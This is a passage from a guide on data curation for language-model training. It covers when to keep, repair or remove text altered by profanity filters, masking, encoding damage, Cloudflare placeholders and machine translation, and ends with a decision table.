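Keeping altered text is sensible when the corpus has plenty of correct examples and the alteration doesn't affect the intended use. In the earlier example of 2,000 uses of "medireview" against two million of "medieval", a perfect repair would raise the correct share from 99.9% to 100%. For one word, the resulting improvement would be too small to measure. Running the repair is easy, but somebody has to write the rule, read a sample of matches and repeat the check for each new crawl.

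As a working limit, it is reasonable to keep altered text when it accounts for less than about 1% of a word's mentions and at least several hundred mentions are correct. These numbers are a judgement based on how well models tolerate noise, and no experiment has established them. The Stanford result favouring unfiltered data at very large computing budgets is another reason to keep whole pages, but it doesn't show that a consistently wrong name is harmless.

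A larger corpus doesn't help if it only adds pages from the same forum. "Cassia" is 98% altered, so it needs repair or a better source however large the corpus is. In small languages, much of the available text may be machine-translated, and removing all of it could leave too little to train on.

The intended use of the data can outweigh all of these considerations. A linguist who studies how forum members swear needs the masks and a record of which software made them. For a toxicity test, the original words are necessary even if only a tiny share of the text was altered.

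The table applies these considerations to the main kinds of altered text.

| Altered text | Can it be reversed? | How common is it? | Intended use | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible words, such as "clbuttic" | Almost always | Rare beside the correct word | General training | Keep, or repair if a tested rule exists |
| Distorted names, such as "Cbuttia" | Usually, once the rule is known | Most mentions of the name | Knowledge of the subject | Repair, and add unfiltered sources |
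| Ordinary replacements, such as "butt" | Only with false repairs | Common on one forum, rare overall | General training | Keep, with the site as a label |
| Masks | Only by guessing | Common on some forums | General training | Keep and label, and add unmasked text from other sources |
| Masks | Only by guessing | Any amount | Toxicity or dialect tests | Remove from the test, or obtain the originals |
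| Encoding damage | Exactly, if no characters are missing | Any amount | Any training | Repair, and delete long runs of junk |
| Cloudflare's placeholder in contact details | Exactly, from the HTML | Common | General training | Replace with the corpus's own marker |
| Cloudflare's placeholder in code | Exactly, from the HTML | Any amount | Training on code | Repair, or remove the sample if the HTML is gone |
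| Machine translations whose originals are in the corpus | No, but the original is available | Many copies | Training in a large language | Remove most copies |
| Machine translations in a small language | No | A large share of the text | Training in that language | Keep the better ones, label them and add local writing |
| Any of these | Any | Any amount | Research on how websites change text | Keep, and record the rule and date |
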